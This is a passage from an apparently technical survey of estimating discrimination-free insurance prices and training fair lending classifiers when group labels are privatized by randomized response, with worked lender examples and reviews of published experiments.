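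The overall loss can also be low when the model fits a small group poorly, because R(f) weights each group by its size. If B made up 5% of applicants, an average squared error of 0.04 in B's predictions (a typical error of about 20 percentage points) would add only 0.002 to the total. The same happens with small subgroups within a group. For example, the price for a smoker uses the prediction for male smokers, and the portfolio may have few of them.

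### Linear regression in closed form

When each f_d is linear, f_d(x) = x′β_d, minimizing the corrected loss with squared error gives

β̂_d = (Σ_i W_d(s_i) x_i x_i′)⁻¹ Σ_i W_d(s_i) x_i y_i

This is weighted least squares with some negative weights, which much standard software rejects. The analyst can avoid the problem by calculating the two sums separately for each reported label and then combining them. For group B at ε = ln 3, each sum is 1.5 times the sum over people who report B, minus 0.5 times the sum over people who report A. The party that holds the labels could therefore send the insurer a few totals for each reported label instead of individual records.

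The usual standard errors for weighted regression are wrong here, because they do not account for the randomness of the labels. A "sandwich" estimator does. With e_i as the residual of record i in group d's fit, and G as the first sum in the formula, the covariance matrix of β̂_d is approximately

G⁻¹ (Σ_i W_d(s_i)² e_i² x_i x_i′) G⁻¹

For a model of B's approvals with no features, this gives the 1.7 points above.

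### The label as one regressor in a pooled model

A simpler model has a single equation for everyone, in which membership of B shifts the outcome by a constant:

Y = β₀ + β₁ · 1{D = B} + γ′X + error

The discrimination-free price is then β₀ + β₁p + γ′x, where p is group B's share, so everyone's price includes the same amount for the label, β₁p. Lindholm and colleagues show that, in additive models like this one, total premiums also equal total expected claims.

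The analyst cannot simply put the reported label into the equation. Wang (2008), in *A Moment Substitution Approach to Fitting Linear Regression Models with Categorical Covariates*, works out the correction for a label with two categories. Least squares needs only the variances and covariances of the variables, and each of them has a simple correction:

1. Replace the label with W_B(S), which is 1.5 for people who report B and −0.5 for the rest. It equals the true indicator on average.
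2. Calculate its covariances with Y and with the features. These need no further change, because the noise is unrelated to both.
3. Subtract the variance of the noise, π(1 − π)/(2π − 1)², from the variance of W_B(S).
4. Solve the least squares equations with these values.

Step 3 is easy to forget. In the lender's data, W_B(S) has a covariance of −0.042 with approval and a variance of 0.96, so ordinary regression on it gives a gap of −4.4 percentage points. At ε = ln 3, the noise accounts for 0.75 of that variance. Subtracting it leaves 0.21, and −0.042/0.21 gives the true gap of −20 points.

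With more than two groups, the analyst can use W_d(S) for every group but one. In the matrix of products of these variables, the analyst replaces the diagonal entries with the corrected group shares and the other entries with zeros, because nobody belongs to two groups at once.

*Locally Private Causal Inference for Randomized Experiments* (2023) shows that, when the randomized label records who received a treatment in an experiment, multiplying the naive regression estimate by a known constant makes it consistent. This works because the treatment was assigned at random and is therefore unrelated to the other regressors. The same correction does not generally work for race and sex, which are usually related to income, address and occupation. If the features explain half of the variance in the label, the naive coefficient at ε = ln 3 keeps about 25% of the true effect, compared with 44% with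 no features. Proxy features pick up much of the rest, which is the effect the discrimination-free price should remove from them.

### Likelihood methods

Statisticians had worked on regression with randomized answers long before fairness researchers needed it. van den Hout and Kooiman (2006), in *Estimating the linear regression model with categorical covariates subject to randomized response*, use maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed reports and outcomes most probable. Their algorithm, expectation-maximization (EM), starts from a guess at the parameters and repeats two steps:

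1. For each person, calculate the probability of each true label given the report, the features and the outcome.
2. Refit the model using these probabilities as weights.

In the lender's case, the true approval rates of 60% and 40% are a stable point of this process. At those rates, an approved applicant who reports B has a 46% chance of belonging to B, and one who reports A has a 9% chance. These weights give the correct total of 1,200 approved members of B, 900 who reported B and 300 who reported A. All the weights are between 0 and 1.

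Wang compared this algorithm with the moment correction in simulations. The outcome depended on two randomized labels, with effects of 4 and 15, on an ordinary feature, and on random noise with a standard deviation of 3. Over 5,000 repetitions, the typical (root mean square) error in the coefficient whose true value was 4 was:

| Records | π | Moment correction | Maximum likelihood | True labels |
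|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.9 | 2.53 | 1.07 | 0.79 |
| 60 | 0.8 | 79.86 | 1.61 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 1.24 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

The error with 60 records is enormous because the estimate divides by the corrected variance of a label, which is sometimes near zero. With 1,000 records and π = 0.8, the likelihood method is about as accurate as the moment correction would be with fifteen times as many records. The likelihood method took at least three times as long to run, which mattered more in 2008 than it does now.

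A lender is unlikely to see a gain this large. In Wang's simulation, one label shifts the outcome by five standard deviations of the noise, so the outcome almost reveals the label, and the likelihood method uses this. Randomizing the label in such data does not protect anyone whose outcome is on file. Approval reveals much less about an applicant's group. With two groups, a yes-or-no outcome and no features, the table of reported labels and outcomes has three free numbers and the model has three unknowns, so maximum likelihood gives exactly the same answer as the matrix correction whenever that answer is in the possible range.

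Unlike the corrected loss, the likelihood approach also requires a correct description of how outcomes vary within each group. Claim costs are skewed, with a few very large ones. If an insurer assumes they are normally distributed, the algorithm may treat a large claim as evidence that the customer belongs to the costlier group, and the estimates can be wrong no matter how large the sample is.

For purely categorical data, van den Hout and van der Heijden's *The Analysis of Multivariate Misclassified Data* fits log-linear models, which describe the counts in a table, and also uses EM. Heck's R package RRreg fits linear regressions by maximum likelihood. Another R package, documented in CRAN's *Statistical Methods for the Randomized Response Technique*, fits logistic regressions with a randomized answer as a predictor.

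There is a middle way that needs neither negative weights nor a full distribution for the outcome. Among people with features x who report s,

E[Y | x, s] = Σ_d P(D = d | x, s) · μ(x, d)

The analyst can estimate the probabilities P(D = d | x, s) from the reports and then use ordinary least squares to choose the functions μ(x, d) whose mixture, weighted by those probabilities, best predicts Y. But estimating the probabilities requires a model that guesses people's group from their features, and errors in that model carry over into the prices. Many applicants would also strongly object to a lender having such a model.

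### The trouble with negative weights

Minimizing the corrected loss works well for simple models but can fail badly for flexible ones. Suppose an applicant who reports A was approved, so her outcome is 1, and her weight in B's fit is −0.5. If B's model predicts 1 for her, she adds nothing to the loss. If it predicts −10, her squared error is 121 and she adds −60.5. If the model can change its prediction for her without changing any others, moving that prediction further from 1 always lowers the corrected loss, so the loss has no minimum.

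Restricting predictions to between 0 and 1 keeps the corrected loss finite, but the loss can still be negative, which a real squared error cannot be. For example, a model that memorizes the data can predict the right outcome for everyone who reports B and the wrong one for everyone who reports A. Its corrected loss for group B is then −0.3 per applicant.

Classifiers trained on imperfect labels can have the same problem. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, found that with very flexible models, the loss on the training data goes negative and the model overfits seriously, learning accidental patterns that do not hold for new cases. *Mitigating Overfitting in Supervised Classification from Two Unlabeled Datasets* (2019) studies data that closely resemble the lender's: two sets of records that mix the same two classes in different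 proportions. In its experiments on images of digits and everyday objects, severe overfitting and negative loss occurred together whatever the network, optimizer or loss function, though a linear model did reasonably well. In these studies the noisy label is what the model predicts, while in pricing it determines which model a record trains. The negative weights work the same way in both, but there is less evidence on pricing models.

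Linear models can have this problem too if they have many coefficients. Suppose the lender includes an indicator for each neighbourhood, and one neighbourhood has 40 applicants, of whom 10% belong to B. The weights in B's fit have a positive sum only if more than 10 of the 40 report B. On average 12 will, but there is about a 30% chance that 10 or fewer will. If the sum is negative, the formula still returns a coefficient for the neighbourhood, but that coefficient maximizes the loss instead of minimizing it. *High dimensional errors-in-variables models with dependent measurements* (2015) describes the general problem. When there are far fewer records than features, subtracting a noise term creates many negative eigenvalues, and the loss has no minimum in the corresponding directions.

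The simplest remedy is to keep the group-specific models small and check that the matrix G in the closed form has only positive eigenvalues. Penalizing large coefficients and merging sparse categories also help.

Other remedies change the loss. The true loss for a group cannot be negative, so Kiryo and colleagues stop the corresponding part of the estimate from falling below zero. One can also take its absolute value. According to *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (Wang, Niu and Sugiyama, 2026), such corrections remain consistent, although they bias the estimated loss in finite samples. *SIGUA* (2018) reverses the training step on records whose corrected loss becomes negative, so that the model partly unlearns them.

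A floor at zero suits image recognition better than pricing. A good image classifier's true loss is close to zero, but nobody can predict claims or loan approvals that well. For group B, the best possible model has a loss of 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.072, so the floor takes effect only after a flexible model has overfit from there down to zero. An insurer that uses a neural network therefore also needs to stop training early, based on the corrected loss on held-out records.

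One can also shrink the weights. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016), which uses the inverse matrix to correct a classifier's loss, suggests mixing the response matrix with the identity matrix before inverting it. At ε = ln 3, an equal mixture is equivalent to setting π to 0.875, which gives weights of about 1.17 and −0.17. This makes the fit more stable, but it is no longer consistent. In the lender's data, this method would estimate approval rates of 58.4% and 46.4%, a gap of 12 points instead of 20.

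*Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead* (2020) contrasts this "backward" correction, which inverts the matrix, with a "forward" correction, which adds the known noise to the model's predictions and compares the result with the noisy data. For group labels, the mixture regression in the previous subsection works in much the same way as the forward correction.

### Experiments on insurance data

Zhang and colleagues tested the corrected loss on simulated and real insurance records, with noise of a known rate. The simulation had 5,000 policies with claim costs generated by

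Y = 100 + 4 × age + 100 if a smoker + 120 if a woman + 200 if a woman aged 20 to 40 + noise

where the noise has a standard deviation of 40. Women make up 45% of customers and 80% of smokers. Because the formula is known, one can work out the correct prices. A 30-year-old man costs 220 if he does not smoke and 320 if he does, and a woman of the same age costs 320 more in either case. The discrimination-free prices are 364 and 464, so a smoker pays 100 extra, which is what smoking costs. The unawareness prices are 316 and 576, a difference of 260. A pooled regression without interactions would misprice these customers, because the effect of being a woman changes with age.

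The team randomized the label at three noise levels and fitted small neural networks, with three layers of five neurons each. The last column below applies the correction factor from the section on choosing ε to show roughly how much information the reports carry:

| π | ε | Weights | True labels that 5,000 reports are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.13 and −0.13 | 3,200 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.33 and −0.33 | 1,800 |
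| 0.7 | 0.85 | 1.75 and −0.75 | 800 |

The estimated costs for each group got slightly worse between π = 0.9 and 0.8 and clearly worse between 0.8 and 0.7. This fits the error bound, whose constant rises from 1.25 to 1.67 and then to 2.5. Zhang and colleagues advise against very strong noise because the loss of accuracy may outweigh the gain in privacy. They judged the estimates by how well they matched μ(x, d) and show the results in charts without error figures. The networks were far too small to memorize 5,000 records, so the experiment gives little evidence of how the method behaves with large models, which negative weights affect most.

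The real data came from 1,338 American health insurance customers, with sex as the label and medical spending as the outcome. The researchers knew everyone's sex and added the noise themselves. They fitted linear models to the original features and to features that a neural network had learned from the insurer's own data, without the label. Prediction error on held-out records rose with the noise and fell with the number of records. The learned features made training faster and the results less sensitive to noise, especially at π = 0.7, where the whole data set is equivalent to only about 210 true labels. The same patterns appeared in 8,150 car insurance records, where the models classified customers as high or low risk.

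Learned features suit the arrangement in which an insurer works with a third party, because the insurer can train a large network on exact data and the third party has to fit only a small model with the noisy labels. Using a small model limits the harm from negative weights. But the network learns to predict outcomes without regard to group. If some variable matters for women and not for men, the learned features may blur that difference, and the third party cannot restore it.

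Prediction error is also a poor test of whether a price is discrimination-free. As Lindholm and colleagues point out, the unawareness price is the most accurate price that uses only the features. With enough data, it would predict held-out claims better than the discrimination-free price, so an insurer that chose a pricing method by prediction error alone would end up with proxy discrimination. The simulation is more convincing evidence for the method because its correct group-specific costs are known, so the estimates can be compared with them directly.

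## Training a classifier under a fairness constraint

A pricing model needs a separate prediction for each group, so noisy labels affect every part of the fit. A lender that trains a classifier to approve or reject applicants has an easier problem, because only the fairness requirement involves the label. Among all rules whose gap between groups is small enough, the lender wants the one that makes the fewest mistakes:

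minimize P(Ŷ ≠ Y) subject to |gap between groups| ≤ α

Here α is the tolerance. The lender can count the classifier's mistakes from features and outcomes alone, so randomizing the group labels does not affect that count. It does distort the fairness constraint, and a classifier may satisfy it on the reported labels but violate it on the true ones.

### How training takes account of the constraint

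Several of the methods below build on an algorithm that Agarwal and colleagues published in 2018. It turns the constrained problem into a series of ordinary classification problems by setting up a game between a "learner", who picks classifiers, and an "auditor", who puts a price on gaps:

1. The auditor sets a starting price for each kind of gap.
2. The learner finds the classifier with the lowest total cost, counting both mistakes and priced gaps.
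3. The auditor raises the price of any gap that exceeds the tolerance, and the learner tries again.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, the final rule picks one of the learner's classifiers at random for each applicant.

Suppose the auditor's penalty counts a 10-point lead in approval rate for applicants who report A as much as mistakes on 1% of all applicants. If 4,000 applicants report B and 6,000 report A, approving someone who reports B reduces the penalty by the equivalent of a quarter of a mistake, and approving someone who reports A increases it by a sixth of one. The classifier does not see the report, so its approval threshold depends on the mix of reports among people with the same features. In a neighbourhood where 90% of applicants belong to B, 70% report B at ε = ln 3, and the best classifier approves anyone with at least a 44% chance of repaying. Where 10% belong to B, 30% report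 it, and the threshold is 52%.

The classifier narrows the gap by using address as a proxy for group, in B's favour. The discrimination-free price is designed to remove such proxy effects, so a lender has to choose between narrowing the gap and removing them.

### Tightening the tolerance

The simplest way to handle randomized labels is to train on them with a stricter limit on the gap. In *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) proved that a limit on the true gap is equivalent to a smaller limit on the reported gap. Let h_B be the share of people reporting B who belong to A, and h_A the share of people reporting A who belong to B. The attenuation factor from the audit equals 1 − h_A − h_B, so to limit the true gap to α, the lender trains with the tolerance (1 − h_A − h_B)α. At ε = ln 3 the factor is 0.4375, so the lender limits the reported gap to 0.875 points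 to limit the true gap to 2 points. This works with any training method that accepts a tolerance, without other changes to the method.

Using the flip rates in this formula is an easy mistake. They are 25% for both groups, which would give a multiplier of 0.5 and a limit of 1 point on the reported gap. The error is small in the example, where a reported gap of 1 point corresponds to a true gap of 2.3 points. If B made up 5% of applicants, the correct multiplier would be 0.12, and the same mistake would allow a true gap of 8.4 points.

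Under equalized odds, each rate has its own attenuation factor. With the audit's numbers, a 2-point tolerance becomes 0.84 points for true-positive rates and 1.00 point for false-positive rates.

Lamy and colleagues tested the rule on COMPAS, a data set of 7,918 people with criminal convictions. The task is to predict who will reoffend, and the group label is race. They flipped 15% of the race labels, which corresponds to an ε of 1.73. Averaged over three random splits of the data, the classifier trained with the scaled tolerance had roughly the true gap they asked for and made slightly more errors than one trained on true labels. A classifier trained on the noisy labels without scaling far exceeded the limit. A third approach, which tried to clean the labels before training, lost much more accuracy. Each test set held about 1,600 people, too few to measure a gap to within a point or two,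 so the evidence is weak.

### Constraints in corrected form

A single multiplier works for differences between two groups, but not for false discovery rates, the share of approved applicants who fail to repay. For these rates, the wrong shares h_A and h_B apply to approved applicants only. The classifier determines who is approved, so the multiplier cannot be calculated before training.

Celis, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes*, instead write the matrix correction into the constraint. For each candidate classifier f, they estimate group d's rate as

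Γ_d(f) = (row d of Q⁻¹) · u(f) / (row d of Q⁻¹) · w(f)

where Q is the response matrix with reported labels as rows. For false discovery rates, u(f) lists the share of applicants who report each label, got approved and would not repay, and w(f) lists the share who report each label and got approved. In the lender's data, 285 of the 1,950 approved applicants who report B would not repay, a rate of 14.6%. The correction turns these counts into 240 and 1,200, which gives the true rate of 20%. For A, the reported rate is 10.9% and the true one 10%.

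Training then minimizes the usual loss while keeping the lowest Γ_d at least τ times the highest. Celis and colleagues chose a ratio because it matches the four-fifths rule. The lender's original decisions pass that rule only by reported labels, so with τ = 0.8 they satisfy an uncorrected constraint but violate the corrected one. The classifier must also approve a minimum share of applicants from every group, because a ratio of two tiny estimated rates is mostly noise.

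The method handles several groups, unequal flip rates, and many definitions of fairness. Its proof assumes that each label is correct more than half the time, which excludes the case of five groups at ε = ln 3, where people report truthfully 43% of the time. The matrix still has an inverse, so the method can run. However, the constraints are not convex, so the solver may miss the best classifier, which is the one the guarantee covers.

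Celis and colleagues compared methods on the Adult data, census records of 48,842 people, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They recorded 30% of women as men and 10% of men as women. These are averages over 50 repetitions, and the last column divides the lower group's rate of high-income predictions by the higher group's:

| Training method | Accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
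| No constraint | 80% | 0.31 |
| Uncorrected constraint, target 0.9 | 76% | 0.68 |
| Scaled tolerance, 10 points | 78% | 0.69 |
| Scaled tolerance, 4 points | 67% | 0.85 |
| Scaled tolerance, 1 point | 35% | 0.99 |
| Corrected constraint, target 0.7 | 77% | 0.74 |
| Corrected constraint, target 0.9 | 76% | 0.85 |

The corrected constraint reached a ratio of 0.85 with much less loss of accuracy than the scaled tolerance. But only 24% of the people in the data earn more than $50,000, so predicting a low income for everyone would be right 76% of the time. The fairest classifiers in the table are barely more accurate than that, so they gain almost nothing from the features. The paper also describes measuring the ratios on a noisy copy of the test data, which would make every method look fairer than it was.

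### Too few applicants

Both methods give the correct constraint on average, but either can fail in a sample of ordinary size. With 10,000 applicants at ε = ln 3, the reported gap has a standard error of about 1 point, which is more than the 0.875 points the lender is trying to enforce. Reducing the margin of error for the true gap from the audit's 4.6 points to 2 would take about 52,000 applicants.

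Training makes this worse because it searches for a classifier that passes. Suppose the lender considers 100 unrelated classifiers, each with a true gap of 8 points and so an expected reported gap of 3.5. Each has about a 0.5% chance of having a reported gap under 0.875 points, but the chance that at least one does is 39%. With true labels and a 2-point limit, that chance would be less than one in 100,000. A flexible model class contains far more than 100 candidates.

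Lamy and colleagues acknowledge that noisier labels need larger samples, and refer to Mozannar and colleagues for the exact relationship. The guarantee that Celis and colleagues prove also shows this need. With high probability, their classifier makes no more mistakes than the best fair one, and its ratio falls short of the target by at most 3δ, where the user sets the slack δ. For a linear rule with ten features in the lender's example and δ = 0.05, that probability becomes meaningful only with about 700 billion applicants. Proofs of this kind always overstate the sample size needed, but noisier labels do require more data.

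### Training first, adjusting afterwards

Mozannar and colleagues split the applicants into two halves. They train a classifier on one half with the learner-auditor game, using the reported group labels and a loose fairness tolerance. On the other half, they estimate how unfair the classifier is with respect to the true group labels and adjust its decisions to compensate. The adjustment has only a few unknowns, so the search is unlikely to find a rule that meets the fairness constraint only by luck.

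The adjustment builds on a rule by Hardt, Price and Srebro, who change some decisions at random, at rates that depend on the person's group. With randomized labels, the rates can depend only on the report. Let c(ŷ, s) be the chance of final approval for an applicant who reports s and whom the trained classifier approved (ŷ = 1) or rejected (ŷ = 0). With two groups there are four such numbers. Averaged over the reports that someone with true label d might make, the chance of final approval is

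c*(ŷ, d) = π · c(ŷ, d) + (1 − π)/(k − 1) · Σ_{s≠d} c(ŷ, s)

The final approval rate among members of group d with outcome y is then

R(y, d) = c*(0, d) · P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = y, D = d) + c*(1, d) · P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, D = d)

The trained classifier does not use the report, so the lender can estimate the probabilities on the right with the matrix correction. It chooses the numbers c(ŷ, s) to

minimize Σ_{ŷ,d} [P(Ŷ = ŷ, D = d, Y = 0) − P(Ŷ = ŷ, D = d, Y = 1)] · c*(ŷ, d)

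subject to |R(y, d) − R(y, A)| ≤ α for every group d and for y = 0 and 1,

and 0 ≤ c(ŷ, s) ≤ 1.

The objective is approvals of people who would not repay minus approvals of people who would, which equals the error rate up to a constant. The objective and constraints are linear in the unknowns, so standard software solves the problem at once, and a solution always exists because approving everybody satisfies the constraints. The objective printed in the paper combines counts by reported label with the c* values, which would apply the noise twice. Counts by reported label should be paired with c, and counts by true label with c*.

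### Why the naive adjustment fails

Treating reports as true labels means choosing the values c(ŷ, s) to equalize approval rates between people who report A and people who report B. In the audit example, this left a true gap of 14 points. We can find the adjustment that closes the true gap by treating the lender's original decisions as the trained classifier and assuming that approval rates are the same for applicants who would repay and those who would not. If the lender keeps every approval and also approves a fraction x of the rejected applicants who report B, then B's true approval rate is 40% + 60% × 0.75x and A's is 60% + 40% × 0.25x.

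| Adjustment | x | Reported gap (A minus B) | True gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.75 | 20 |
| Naive | 17% | 0 | 14 |
| Corrected | 57% | −20.5 | 0 |

The corrected adjustment brings both groups to 65.7% for both kinds of applicant, so it satisfies equalized odds. Measured by reported labels, it looks heavily biased in favour of B, so nobody aiming for parity on those labels would choose it.

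With true labels, the lender could close the gap by approving 600 rejected members of B, but with randomized reports it has to approve about 1,170 rejected applicants, 400 of whom belong to A. At a keep probability of 60%, it would have to approve every rejected applicant who reports B, and at lower probabilities it would also have to reject some applicants it had approved.

In this example, the program would approve everyone rather than choose x = 57%, because 87% of applicants would repay and the objective counts refusing a good borrower as equal to making a bad loan. A real lender should weight the two terms by the cost of each mistake, which leaves the constraints unchanged.

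The adjustment also makes decisions depend on a device's coin flips. In the example, a rejected member of B has a 43% chance of being accepted on a second decision, compared with 14% for a rejected member of A. Applicants who learn how the rule works have a reason to tell the device they belong to B, and if they do so falsely, the known flip rate no longer describes the errors in the group labels.

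### Which error pays for privacy

Mozannar and colleagues bound the error and the discrimination at each step. Discrimination here means the largest gap in true- or false-positive rates. Let C be the cost of privacy from the audit bound, 1.5 in the example, and P the share of applicants in the smallest combination of group and outcome. Let ℜ and ℜ′ be the Rademacher complexity of the models on half the data and on about a quarter of that smallest combination, and V the cap on the auditor's total prices. With high probability, the trained classifier satisfies

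error ≤ best fair error + 4ℜ + 4√(ln(8/δ)/n)

discrimination ≤ (5C/P²) · (2/V + 6ℜ′ + 10√(2 ln(64k/δ)/(nP)))

The error bound contains no C. The best fair classifier is also fair by reported labels, so the constraint does not exclude it, and the learner counts mistakes on exact data. Discrimination pays for privacy instead, and C multiplies a term that grows with the flexibility of the model. After the adjustment, the bounds are

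error ≤ best fair error + (5C/P²) · (2/V + 10ℜ′ + 18k√(2 ln(64k/δ)/(nP)))

discrimination ≤ (8kC²/P²) · √(ln(64/δ)/(2n))

Discrimination no longer depends on how flexible the model is, though it now depends on C squared. The flexibility term appears in the error instead. This follows from a result by Woodworth and colleagues that the best adjustment increases the error by at most the amount of discrimination it has to remove.

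The constants are too large for the bounds to guide practice. For the lender's 10,000 applicants, the last bound is about 190, although no gap can exceed 1. The tolerance for the training step in the theory is 30 points, which is more than the gap in the original decisions, so the constraint would have no effect. A lender has to choose its own tolerances and check the results. Splitting the data also makes gaps harder to detect. With 5,000 applicants at ε = ln 3, a gap in false-positive rates can be detected reliably only if it exceeds about 22 points.

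Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on the Adult data, using logistic regression with sex as the group label. They trained on 75% of the records and repeated the experiment over ten random splits. They compared the two-step method only with its first step, the training step, used alone. The two-step method had lower discrimination at every privacy level, but it made more mistakes, though fewer as ε grew. The training step alone kept its accuracy when ε was small because the noise had shrunk the reported gap so much that the constraint had no effect.

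### A collector who holds the true labels

The trade-offs are different if people trust somebody with their true labels. In *Differentially Private Fair Learning*, Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2019) consider a regulator that holds the labels while a company holds the rest of the data. The regulator trains the fair model on the combined data and adds noise so that the model reveals little about anyone's label. Encrypting the computation would not provide this protection, because the finished model can itself reveal labels. A support vector machine, for example, contains some of its training records, so if race is a feature, the model reveals the race of those people.

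They modify two existing methods. In one, the regulator takes a classifier trained without group labels, counts its decisions by group and outcome, adds noise to the counts and solves the Hardt adjustment. At ε = ln 3, the noise typically changes each count by around two people. When the lender instead uses randomized reports to count the 240 approved members of B who would not repay, the coin flips typically change the count by about 22. But the adjusted rule needs the true group label of every future applicant, a requirement that *Stochastic Differentially Private and Fair Learning* (2022) calls unrealistic.

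The other method adds noise inside the learner-auditor game. The auditor sees noisy gaps, and the learner chooses at random among classifiers, favouring those with low cost. The finished model needs no labels at decision time, but every round uses up privacy, so the regulator cannot simply run more rounds to get closer to the best answer. The two kinds of privacy distribute the cost differently, as Mozannar and colleagues point out:

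| | Error bound | Discrimination bound |
|---|---|---|
| True labels with a trusted party, noise in training | Worsens with privacy and model flexibility | Worsens with privacy and model flexibility |
| Randomized reports, training step only | Unaffected by privacy | Worsens more sharply with privacy, and with model flexibility |
| Randomized reports, after adjustment | Worsens with privacy and model flexibility | Worsens most sharply with privacy, but not with model flexibility |

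Jagielski and colleagues also show why privacy requires more noise when classifiers may not use the group label at decision time. The noise needed to hide one person's influence is proportional to how much changing that person's label can move the lowest error any classifier can reach with a gap of at most γ. The error moves by on the order of 1/n if classifiers may use the label, but it can move by 1/(γn) if they may not, which is about 50 times as much for a 2-point limit.

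Jagielski and colleagues tested both methods on about 2,000 records of American communities, predicting which have high rates of violent crime. The adjustment method gave good trade-offs between error and fairness at reasonable values of ε. The game-based method did not, and they estimate that it would need around 20,000 records to do as well.

More recent work has extended the trusted model to several data holders. Xue and Yu (2026), in *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy*, study organizations such as hospitals, each of which adds noise to its own summaries before sharing them. People have to trust their own hospital but not the others. The classifier they estimate approves a person when the chance of a good outcome exceeds a threshold that depends on the group:

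½ + τ/(2p_A) for A and ½ − τ/(2p_B) for B

Here p_A and p_B are the group shares and τ is the smallest shift that brings the gap within tolerance. With the lender's groups and τ = 0.06, the thresholds are 54% for A and 40% for B, so the threshold moves further for the smaller group. To find τ, each organization counts its members' scores in nested intervals and adds noise to the counts. One person's record affects only one interval at each level of nesting, so the analyst can test many thresholds with little extra noise.

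Xue and Yu split the classifier's excess error into the error due to the difficulty of the task, the error from private classification, the error from fairness without privacy, and the additional error from enforcing fairness privately. Their rule also needs the group label at decision time. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh's 2025 paper, by contrast, keeps local privacy and changes how people randomize their responses.

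### When some people give true labels

Mozannar and colleagues adapt the game to data in which some applicants disclose their true group label and the rest disclose nothing. The learner counts mistakes on everyone, and the auditor measures gaps only among those who disclosed. If a random 2,000 of the lender's 10,000 applicants disclosed, the auditor would have about as much information about the groups as from 10,000 randomized reports at ε = ln 3, which are equivalent to about 2,190 true labels.

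People rarely disclose their group at random. For equalized odds, the method remains consistent if the decision to disclose depends only on a person's group and outcome, not on their features. Otherwise, the gap among volunteers can be misleading. If approved members of B were twice as likely to disclose as rejected ones, their approval rate among volunteers would be 57% instead of 40%, and a 20-point gap between the groups would appear to be 3 points. Randomized response avoids this problem if its protection persuades everyone to take part.

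A lender might also have both kinds of data. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *When Fairness Meets Privacy*, study data with 20% true labels and 80% randomized ones. Their system, FairSP, works in three stages:

1. It trains a model on the randomized records to predict the reported label from the features. It then applies this model to the people with true labels to estimate the response matrix.
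2. It uses that matrix to train another model that predicts the true label, and replaces the randomized labels with its predictions.
3. It trains a neural network to predict the outcome while other networks try to guess each person's group from its internal representation. Training penalizes the main network when they succeed.

With randomized response the matrix is already known, so estimating it can only add error. The estimate also assumes that the features determine the group. If the features carried no information about the group, the model would predict the same mix of reports for everyone, and both rows of the lender's matrix would come out as 60% and 40% instead of 75% and 25%. The replacement labels also create a privacy problem, because they give the lender a guess at the true group of each person who chose to randomize. Lamy and colleagues count avoiding such guesses as an advantage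 of their method.

On the Adult data at ε = 0.5, with averages over five runs and gaps in percentage points, the results were:

| Training data and method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | True-positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 84.8% | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| Sex removed from the features | 84.9% | 8.4 | 4.1 |
| True labels only | 84.9% | 8.4 | 4.1 |
| Randomized labels only | 84.7% | 8.4 | 4.1 |
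| Scaled tolerance | 84.1% | 8.1 | 3.5 |
| Both kinds of label, uncorrected | 84.8% | 8.1 | 3.4 |
| FairSP | 84.7% | 7.8 | 2.3 |

FairSP had the smallest gaps, as it broadly did on the paper's two other data sets. But no method changed the demographic parity gap much, and deleting the sex column alone achieved about half of the total improvement. The true-positive gaps varied by more than a point from run to run, which is about the size of FairSP's lead over using both kinds of label uncorrected. The user sets the limit in the scaled tolerance, so a stricter setting might have given a smaller gap with a larger loss of accuracy.

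Chen and colleagues also reduced the share of true labels to 0.02%, about five people, and FairSP's gaps stayed fairly stable. Five people provide little information about a response matrix, so the benefit at that level must come mostly from other parts of the system.

### Methods tested side by side

Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023), in *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, compared 14 classifiers on four data sets. Two had no fairness constraint, seven assumed correct group labels, three allowed for noisy group labels and two used no group labels. The researchers flipped between 10% and 90% of the sex labels, trained each classifier ten times and measured fairness using the true labels.

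Four classifiers did well throughout: the method of Mozannar and colleagues; the learner-auditor game it builds on, which received the noisy labels without any correction; a method that reweights the training records; and a method that uses no group labels and gives more weight to regions where the model makes many errors. The two remaining noise-tolerant methods were often inaccurate. Ghosh and colleagues concluded that complex noise-tolerant methods may not always be necessary. They left out the corrected constraints of Celis and colleagues because the published code did not support their fairness measure.

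The test was too easy to settle the question. When half the labels are flipped, no method can use them to find or close a gap. Most of the fair classifiers still stayed fair at that level, so something other than the labels must have been responsible. On two of the data sets, even the unconstrained classifiers had roughly equal odds. The fairness measure also averages the signed gaps in false-positive and true-positive rates, so a classifier that gives women a false-positive rate 10 points higher and a true-positive rate 10 points lower than men would get a perfect score.

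The method that doesn't use group labels still needs them for checking. Ghosh and colleagues recommend testing it on data with known groups before using it, and monitoring it afterwards in case the population changes.

### Which method fits which case

The choice of method depends mainly on whether the final decision may use the applicant's report. If it may not, or if future applicants will not be asked for one, the lender should constrain the training. The scaled tolerance is enough when there are two groups and the limit is on differences. The corrected constraints are better when there are several groups, or when the limit is on ratios or false discovery rates. With either approach, the model should be simple, and the lender should measure the corrected gap on applicants it did not train on, because the model will look fairer on the training data than it is.

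If the decision may use the reported group label, the two-step method suits a flexible model that would otherwise overfit the constraint. The method needs many applicants in even the smallest combination of group and outcome, and a lender willing to explain why two identical applicants can get different decisions.

A regulator or other trusted body that holds true group labels can get more accurate results by adding noise during training instead of randomizing the labels. With a few thousand records, it should adjust an existing classifier, provided it can supply labels at decision time. With tens of thousands, it can train under the constraint. If only volunteers disclose their group, the lender can let the auditor work from the volunteers' labels alone, as long as the lender has reason to think the choice to disclose is unrelated to the features.

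These methods may all be unavailable in American consumer lending. Jagielski and colleagues read the law as barring race from the development of credit models as well as from their use, which would rule out even a constraint that only affects training. A lender whose self-test revealed a gap would then have to close it by other means, such as choosing among models it had trained without group labels.

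## When the noise rate is unknown or wrong

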